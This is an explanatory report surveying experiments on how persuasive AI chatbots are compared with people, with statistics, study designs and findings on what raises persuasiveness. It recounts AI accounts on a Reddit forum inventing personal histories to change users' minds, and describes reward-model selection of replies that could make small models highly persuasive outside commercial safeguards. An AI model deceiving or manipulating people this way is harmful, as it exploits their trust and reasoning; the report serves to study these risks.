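# How persuasive AI systems are, and what this means for negotiation and democratic deliberation

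## What is persuasion, and how is it measured?

AI persuasion occurs when an AI system changes people's beliefs, preferences or actions by communicating with them. Researchers study it mostly through short written conversations. In a typical case, a woman reads a proposal for a higher tax on flights and rates her support at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. She then spends ten minutes talking with a chatbot instructed to argue for the tax, which gives her figures on emissions, prices and who flies most. Afterwards, she rates her support at 55. The chatbot may have caused the 15-point increase, but if she had never thought about flight taxes before, her rating might have changed anyway.

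Most methods in this field are designed to separate those two possibilities. The question drew wide attention after Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general. Elections, fundraising drives and fights over legislation depend on persuading enough people, and a chatbot can hold many conversations at once.

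The chatbots in these studies run on large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers by having the program predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue any text it receives, including a conversation. A prompt is the written instruction the model gets before or during that conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told the model in one prompt only to be as persuasive as it could, and in others they prescribed a method, such as storytelling or presenting evidence. Post-training is further training after the model has learned from general text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests, and it can also make a model more persuasive.

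### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. For example, a friend who wants a woman to support a tax on flights might show her who takes most of the flights. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, as when the friend makes her feel that only a selfish person could hesitate. Deception, usually counted as a form of manipulation, is causing a false belief on purpose. The friend would be deceiving her if he invented a study. Coercion narrows a person's options by force or threat, as when her employer tells her to sign a petition for the tax or lose her job.

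The line between persuasion and manipulation is contested, partly because researchers define the terms differently. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" to cover both manipulation and "rational persuasion", meaning appeals to evidence and sound argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, describes an older scheme from medical ethics that puts rational persuasion at one end and irresistible threats at the other, and calls everything in between manipulation. That definition of manipulation is so broad that it would seem to include wearing a suit to a job interview.

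The harder disagreement is over what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each definition has counterexamples. If manipulation is hidden influence, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is not manipulating anyone, because nagging is done openly. The trickery definition covers Iago, who feeds Othello false suspicions, but not open peer pressure, while the pressure definition covers nagging and peer pressure but not Iago. Even accurate information can be a borderline case, because someone chose which facts to present, as a chatbot does when it is instructed to argue one side.

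In practice, honest argument and manipulation also occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A rating scale measures how much the client's view changed, but not which tactic changed it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore search the transcripts for manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and separately measure how participants' beliefs and choices change. They call the second measure persuasive efficacy, because the change may come from honest arguments as well as from the cues.

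### The standard experiment

Most studies share one design, which two large British projects illustrate well. Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 participants in 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest between chatbots and expert humans.

Participants, usually members of the public who take online surveys for pay, read a policy statement and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. In the 2025 experiments they answered three such questions per policy, which gives a steadier score than a single answer would. A computer then assigns each person at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group. People who like arguing about politics with a chatbot differ from people who don't, so researchers use random assignment to make the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation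 they have.

The control group often chats too. In the 2026 study its members talked with ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a neutral, non-political subject. Whatever comes from merely using a chatbot, or from answering the same question twice, then appears in both groups and cancels out. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average in 2025, and in 2026 the median was fourteen. Everyone then rates the policy again, and the researchers calculate:

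persuasive effect = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group

Suppose the persuasion group's average answer is 62 at the end and the control group's is 52. The persuasive effect is the difference, 10 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0 to 100 scale. This is an average effect over many people. We can't calculate the effect on the woman who moved from 40 to 55, because nobody knows what she would have answered after a chat about gardening.

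That average is uncertain, because a different sample of participants would have given a slightly different number. The size of the uncertainty depends on how many people took part and how much their ratings vary. Ratings vary a great deal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that disclose their persuasive aim, the average rating rose from 50.06 before the conversation to 60.73 after it. Measuring the persuasive effect would require subtracting a control group's change from that rise. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was about 26 points before the conversation and 27 after.

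With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 27, the standard error of the invented 10-point effect is 27 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.7 points. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, or from 6.7 to 13.3 points in this example. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true average effect. With only 50 people per group, the interval would run from −0.6 to 20.6, so the 10-point difference could be due to chance. People who start high tend to end high, so adjusting for the first rating removes much of the noise. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, this adjustment narrows the interval for the groups of 500 to between 8 and 12.

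The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group flip cards that also favoured one side, so their results measure how much more a chatbot influences people than one-sided reading does. Those results are not comparable with an effect measured against a control group that made small talk.

### What a 10-point shift means

A 10-point shift in the average does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. The table shows three invented groups of 100 people, and in each group the average rises from 52 to 62.

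| What happens | Share who cross from below 50 to above it |
|---|---|
| 50 people go from 30 to 40, and 50 go from 74 to 84 | 0% |
| 10 people go from 0 to 100, and 90 do not move | 10% |
| 80 people go from 45 to 57.5, and 20 stay at 80 | 80% |

How many people change sides for a given average shift depends on where people start and who moves. Simon illustrates an average 10-point shift with a drinker who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer and still preferring white wine. In the 2026 contest, however, 48% of the participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, though some of them might also have switched after a neutral chat.

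Akbulut and colleagues measure flipped and strengthened beliefs separately. For people who initially disagree with the chatbot's position, they count a belief as flipped if the rating crosses 50 toward that position. For people who begin neutral or in agreement, they count whether the belief grew stronger.

### Attitudes, intentions and actions

A rating of a policy measures an attitude. An intention is what someone plans to do, such as vote for a candidate, and an action is what they actually do. Percentage points have a different meaning for actions, where they measure the change in the share of people who act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged participants to sign real petitions. The study counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and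 pressed the button. In the first of its two experiments, the models increased signing by 12.8 percentage points, or about 13 extra signatures for every 100 people.

In that experiment, attitudes could not stand in for actions, even though they are much easier to measure. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the increase in support for a petition had almost no correlation with the increase in signing (0.05).

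A rating taken a minute after the chat measures the immediate effect, and perhaps also some politeness if participants guess what the researchers hope to see. To find lasting effects, researchers contact the same people later and compare the groups again. Hackenburg and colleagues did so after one month in the 2025 project and after five to ten months in the 2026 contest. Not everyone answers the second time, so a fair comparison of immediate and later ratings includes only the people who gave both.

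AI developers also want scores for models they have not yet released, and for tactics too harmful to try on the public, so many tests replace the human participant with a second language model. In one, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to talk a simulated victim into donating money. In another, it tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine such methods on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one method, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two but last on a third. The average agreement among the eight reliable methods was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Refusals explain part of this disagreement. A model that declines to play the con artist scores zero on that test, however persuasive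 it might have been, so the score mixes ability with willingness. Experiments with people are slower and more expensive, but they measure directly whether people are persuaded.

### How much people persuade each other

Whether 10 points is a lot depends on how much ordinary persuasion changes opinions, and political advertising changes them little. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Each week, a random part of a national sample watched campaign advertisements while the control group watched one for car insurance. On average, an advertisement moved people's opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points,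 too little to distinguish from zero.

The largest weekly estimate in the series was 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*. A team that had run only that week's experiment might have concluded that its advertisement was unusually persuasive, but the 59 results varied no more than expected by chance. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect on vote shares in a field experiment with real advertisements.

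Conversation can be more persuasive. In Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), 56 canvassers went door to door in the Miami area and talked with voters for about ten minutes. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to consider transgender people's experience in that light. The control group talked about recycling instead. Of the 1,825 people randomised, 501 came to the door. Those who had the conversation about prejudice rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer" than the control group did, and they were still more accepting three months later. For comparison, Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

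The same voters' views on policy moved less. In the first two follow-up surveys, the groups did not differ in their support for a law against discrimination. The researchers suspected that many people in the control group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. The groups then differed by 0.36 points on a seven-step scale from −3 to +3, equivalent to 6 points out of 100. At three months the difference was 0.30, or 5 points.

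These baselines only roughly match the AI experiments. Voters in 2016 had strong and settled views of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues chose policies with middling public support for the first round of the 2025 experiments, so that ratings could move in either direction. Broockman and Kalla presented their follow-up surveys as unrelated to the canvassing, so politeness is unlikely to explain their results. Chatbot studies usually collect the second rating in the same session, moments after the conversation.

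## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

In written conversations with strangers, the strongest AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. As recently as 2025, the pooled evidence suggested that AI systems and people were about equally persuasive. Both findings come from studies that gave humans and AI systems the same persuasive task.

### Early comparisons

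IBM's Project Debater, which its developers described in 2021, debated people live in front of an audience. It searched a large body of text for claims about the motion, grouped them by theme and delivered short speeches. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) point out in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* that its debates were short and simplified, in a format that no tournament uses. Even so, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, it could not match the professional debaters it faced. Roush and colleagues built their own system, DeepDebater, from language models and a library of over 3 million pieces of evidence from school and college debates. It won 17 of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases. But another language model judged those debates, so we don't know whether DeepDebater would have changed the minds of a human audience.

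A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which pooled the results of earlier experiments, found AI and human persuaders about equally effective. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested single written arguments in 2024 and found its model Claude 3 roughly as persuasive as human writers.

Political consultants were no more persuasive than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages by consultants and by GPT-4 about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 points further than the consultants' when both argued for a statement, and 2.4 points further when both argued against it.

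That advantage came from the right-leaning messages. GPT-4 did better than the consultants when it argued that elections are rigged, that vaccine mandates are bad policy and, less clearly, that deportations are good policy. On the left-leaning versions of these messages, the two were about level. The gap may therefore be due as much to weak right-leaning messages from these particular consultants as to GPT-4's skill.

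### Live debates and a quiz for money

Unlike a written message, a debater can answer objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 Americans a motion, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. Each participant then debated for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

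GPT-4 and human opponents were about equally persuasive when neither had personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant ended up in closer agreement with the other side were 81% higher than with an ordinary human opponent (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). This means that, if we set aside the cases where GPT-4 and a human would be equally persuasive, GPT-4 would be more persuasive 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). The same details did not make human opponents measurably more persuasive.

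The original paper also reported that GPT-4 with personal details beat GPT-4 without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The correct P-value is 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. Researchers usually require fewer than 5. GPT-4's lead over humans stands, but these data can't show that the personal details caused it.

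The debate format also makes the human baseline look odd. Participants had to argue their assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, they became, on average, more convinced of that side. So the humans GPT-4 was compared with mostly failed to persuade their opponents. They were amateurs writing under a time limit, and their pay did not depend on success. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences per stage and about three in four of its opponents realised they were debating an AI.

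People might try harder to persuade others when they are paid for succeeding. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money when quiz takers followed them. The quiz takers, a separate group for each kind of persuader, answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

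A quiz taker who ignored the persuader would still choose the persuader's answer about half the time, because persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for right and wrong answers equally often. Quiz takers followed human persuaders 59.9% of the time and Claude 67.5% of the time. The human persuaders therefore shifted about 10 answers in every 100, and Claude shifted 17 or 18.

| Persuader argued for | Followed a human | Followed Claude | Claude's lead |
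|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.5 pp |
| The wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% | 10.3 pp |

Claude's lead is smaller on right answers partly because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% right, which left persuaders limited room to raise scores.

The lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It began at about 13 points and fell by roughly 1 point per question, which leaves around 4 points by the tenth. People seem to have learned to distrust Claude when they noticed it was wrong. After they had held firmly to the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The rate for human persuaders hardly fell in the same situation.

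In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did not clearly beat the humans overall (62.6% against 59.3%), although it did when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues reused the human persuaders' results from the first study, which makes the comparison weaker. It's also unclear how much effort the paid human persuaders made. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

### Why the pooled studies found a tie

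Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debates and the quiz. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 27 points, that is about half a point, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 2.5 points.

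This average covers very different results. The seven studies yielded twelve comparisons, and about three quarters of the variation among them reflected real differences rather than chance. Five comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. Seven comparisons tested a single message that people couldn't reply to. The studies also measured different outcomes, such as support for a policy or answers on the quiz. One asked people how effective a pro-vaccination message seemed, though people can think a message is effective without being persuaded by it.

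The meta-analysis gives only weak evidence that AI is more persuasive than people when the model is new and the format is a conversation, although *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws that conclusion from it. Neither the model, the format nor the subject explained the differences in results on its own. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, with conversations well ahead of single messages, but that calculation fits five coefficients to twelve data points. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise.

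Better evidence comes from a Yale experiment that some of the original researchers repeated with newer models in August 2025. The first version, which supplied nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between a Claude chatbot and a campaign advertisement.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the immigration part of the first experiment, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition that states charge their residents. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate making the case, and a control group watched something unrelated. Support for the policy was 20.3 percentage points higher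 in the chatbot group than in the control group, and 13.5 points higher in the group that watched the advocate.

The minimum wage part was meant to have a human video too, but participants saw a blank page instead because of a fault in the survey. Chen and colleagues used the result from their earlier project in its place, after adjusting it for differences between the two groups of participants. The table gives each effect in percentage points.

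| Persuader | Immigration, August 2025 | Minimum wage, August 2025 | Both issues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Human video | 13.5 | 5.9 (borrowed) | not tested |

Claude came first each time, with Google's and OpenAI's models close together behind it and xAI's Grok usually last. Neighbouring models differ by little more than the margin of error, and on immigration even the gap between first and last could be mostly due to chance. The differences were clearer in the November experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 16.7 points on the minimum wage and Grok 4 by 10.7, with a standard error of about 1.4 for each.

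The comparison with humans is indirect because it sets a conversation against a short video. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could respond to whatever the participant typed. A speaker at an ordinary pace says perhaps 75 to 150 words in 30 to 60 seconds and can't hear the viewer's doubts. If the advocate had talked with each participant for as long as the chatbot did, the gap might have been smaller or disappeared. The experiment usefully compares two things that a campaign could use, but it can't show whether the AI argues better than a person.

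Even the short video on college tuition had a far larger effect than the presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested. Because the video and the advertisements covered such different subjects, the difference between the chatbot's effect and the video's is more informative than the size of either.

### A contest with experts

To compare AI with skilled persuaders, researchers need human experts who talk with the same public for the same length of time and have a strong reason to win. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran such a contest between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 295 human persuaders. Each participant discussed one of ten British policies with a partner by text chat, without being told whether the partner was a person. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all instructed to rely on information.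 The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which prevented them from choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing the results.

The four groups of humans differed in skill, pay and preparation.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
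| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

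Most earlier studies had compared AI with people like the random workers. To find the most persuasive people in this group, the researchers ran a tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations with a separate group of participants over three weeks. Only the most persuasive advanced through the four rounds, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main contest. The winners moved people 2.5 points more than the random workers did, which was less than a third of the gap between the random workers and the AI.

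Debaters were the strongest human group, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Debaters train for years to marshal evidence quickly. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and eleven continental champions. They chose the ten policies by voting for the positions they expected to argue best, and their bonus depended on how they performed relative to the AI.

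Competitive debaters usually try to impress judges, however, and few make a living by changing ordinary people's minds. The canvassers did this for a living at a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person in the first two studies was, because a group average can hide an exceptional individual. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few for a reliable personal average, so the main method pulled each estimate toward the average of that person's group. The best individual's estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates beat the AI by a margin that would normally count as statistically significant, but chance alone would produce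 about 16 such results if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI. The studies can't rule out a rare person who is more persuasive than the AI, but the differences in skill within each group were small compared with the gap between the group and the AI.

The AI was ahead on all ten policies. Its lead was largest, at close to 9 points, among participants who initially opposed the position, and was under 4 points among those who already leaned toward it.

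### Coaching the debaters

Human chess players improved by studying the programs that beat them, and persuaders might do the same. In a second study, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written in their place.

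After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have made them more persuasive. They matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and limited its messages to human length.

The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points in the first of the two studies to 4.1 in the second, after coaching. The table gives the first lead as 4.6 points because it uses a different statistical model of the same conversations. That model estimates a single average effect for the AI across three studies, about 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. The 6.0 comes from a model that estimates the AI's effect separately in each study, and the AI did better than its overall average in the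 study where it first faced the debaters. The 6.0 is the right figure to compare with the 4.1, because both measure the debaters against the AI in the same study. The debaters gained only about 1 point between the two studies, so part of the narrowing came from a slightly weaker performance by the AI.

The course lasted only eight hours, and the debaters had no long run of practice with feedback afterwards. The trial shows that seeing how the AI persuades people isn't enough to match it, but it didn't test what a year of such training would do.

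### Raising money for charity

The last study measured donations directly. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, with an AI about a non-political subject. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve in practice. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

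People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 percentage points more of the £1 than the control group did (about 21 pence), and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 points more than the control group. Claude persuaded more people to give something (a difference of 6.0 points), and those who gave also gave about 13 pence more on average.

Claude's effect was 14.7 points larger than the canvassers' (plausible range 11.3 to 18.1), a direct comparison that doesn't depend on the control group. The ratio of their effects, 21.3 to 6.6, suggests Claude was about three times as effective, but this is much less certain. The control group had only 341 people, and the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

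Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including empathy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of what Claude did differently.

Linch objects that the sums were fractions of a pound, and that people may decide differently about real donations. This is a good objection, because AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 each from money they already had, while the participants were deciding what to do with a coin they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the stakes were low and call for tests with large or recurring gifts. The result still shows that the AI's lead extends beyond ratings on a scale.

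### How far the lead extends

All of these conversations took place in writing. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can use their voice and read expressions, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better (or worse) in courtrooms and negotiations. They respond that other large studies found video only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and found no benefit from adding attentive, non-judgmental listening to video calls. These findings make it less likely that speech alone would close the gap between people and AI, but neither comes from a direct comparison of the two. Broockman and Kalla's canvassers changed attitudes by talking to people on their doorsteps, so written conversations may understate how persuasive canvassers can be.

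The platform also slowed the human persuaders by disabling copy and paste and by preventing them from typing until their partner had replied. The researchers wanted to stop people from pasting in AI-written text, which would have ruined the comparison. They concede that the rules may have held back persuaders who would otherwise use prepared answers. This matters because the debaters matched an AI that was limited to their pace. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap, but nobody has tested that.

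The human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, shared values or open questions in 71% of their conversations. The AI led by 6.0 points in those conversations, which were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts. This is evidence against a related worry, that the debaters and canvassers lost because they traded facts when they might have won with stories or sympathy.

The participants were volunteers from an online survey site who were paid about £12 an hour, and many took part in several sessions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was also more persuasive than humans in people's first sessions, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, divided by characteristics such as age and politics. In the first two studies, people were somewhat more likely to drop out when their partner was human, but the AI remained more persuasive even under unfavourable assumptions about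 those who left. The researchers acknowledge that their studies don't cover people who would never agree to a 14-minute chat about policy.

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments in the style of the forum, and its model GPT-4o was rated above about 78% of human replies, according to Linch. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran AI accounts on the forum itself, where the people they tried to persuade were not paid to take part. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users, judged by how often users said their minds had changed. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests understate how persuasive the models can be.

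Another explanation for the ranking is that the accounts invented personal histories, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Human users who told the truth lacked such material, so the ranking reflects both skill at argument and willingness to lie. The contractors were also judging quality rather than whether anyone changed their mind. The Zurich team abandoned the study after a public outcry over experimenting on people without their consent.

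Everyone in the expert contest was talking with a stranger, but much persuasion happens between people who know each other, as when a doctor messages a patient or a friend urges another to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues have no data on such cases, and they accept that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already trusts. They also accept that experienced salespeople, politicians or negotiators, whom they did not test, might do better than debaters and canvassers.

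Linch concludes that AI is still between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships, holding attention and starting movements. This estimate is based mainly on how little influence AI appears to have had so far, and AI could still clearly outperform people in a short written exchange. Diplomats and salespeople often spend months gaining someone's trust before they ask for anything, and no experiment has yet compared AI with them at this.

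## What makes an AI system persuasive?

A chatbot's persuasiveness depends more on its post-training and instructions than on its size or what it knows about the participant. The changes that increase persuasiveness most also tend to make the chatbot state more facts, so the amount of information may be what changes people's minds. That explanation has passed one demanding test, but some results don't fit it.

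Much of the evidence comes from the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied several features of the chatbot. The 76,977 responses came from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once, and covered 707 political issues. The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. The table shows the persuasive effect without each change and the gain from making it. "Open models" are those whose developers publish the parameters, so that anyone can run and retrain them.

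| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 6.9 pp | 3.6 pp |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 pp | 3.5 pp |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 7.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 pp | 1.6 pp |
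| Personal details about the participant | 8.5 pp | 0.4 pp |

These gains cannot be added up to get the effect of using every method at once, because the methods may overlap. To estimate the combined effect, the researchers used the model, prompt and other settings to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive. Those conversations actually moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

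### Conversation and size

GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from conversation, slightly less than GPT-4.5 did. A chatbot can answer objections over seven turns, but it can also write far more than 200 words, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from replying and how much came from the extra material.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages could still have a true advantage of about 3 points, because a difference of that size falls within the margin of error with 500 people in each group and no adjustment for their first ratings.

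To study the effect of model size, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models by the computing power used in their initial training, which varied more than a thousandfold. Each tenfold increase raised the predicted persuasive effect by 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), so equal gains require ever larger increases in computing power. An earlier experiment, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, found that increases in model size added less and less persuasiveness when models wrote only a short message.

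The effect of size was clearest among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase in size. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the effect was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 1.3 points further than GPT-4.5 and 2.7 points further than Grok 3, although those two models are probably much larger.

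It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points. The two versions are probably the same size and differ in their post-training. A developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain 3.5 points from size alone, according to the fitted formula. OpenAI has not disclosed how it post-trained either version, so outsiders can't tell which change made the model more persuasive, or whether OpenAI intended that effect.

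### Picking the best of twelve replies

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their most successful method used a reward model, which scores candidate replies by how far each is likely to shift the participant's view. They built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how much each person's view had changed. At every turn, the system then follows four steps:

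1. The persuading model reads the conversation so far and drafts at least 12 replies.
2. The reward model predicts how far each draft would move the participant.
3. The system sends the draft with the highest prediction and discards the others.
4. The participant answers, and the system starts again with the longer conversation.

This selection works only if the drafts differ in how persuasive they are. Suppose their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. The best of 12 drafts would then be about 1.6 points better than the average draft, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points.

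Using a reward model to select replies added 2.32 points for two open Llama models, made by Meta, but only 0.63 points for models that OpenAI and xAI had already post-trained. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI and xAI models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but the gain of 0.26 points was too small to distinguish from zero.

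The smaller Llama model has 8 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues report that selection raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

In this experiment, though, the laptop-sized model also needed a reward model. This was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A small group would need much less hardware than a large AI company, but it would still need a capable reward model and a record of what had persuaded people. Such records are now sensitive, and most transcripts from the 2026 contest remain private, partly because others could use them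 to train persuasive models.

Simulated participants might be a cheaper substitute for human ones. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by rewarding it for changing another language model's beliefs. It became more persuasive to that model and to two others not used in training, but remained less persuasive than the leading commercial models. Every listener was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that this training would make a model more persuasive to people.

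### Knowing the participant

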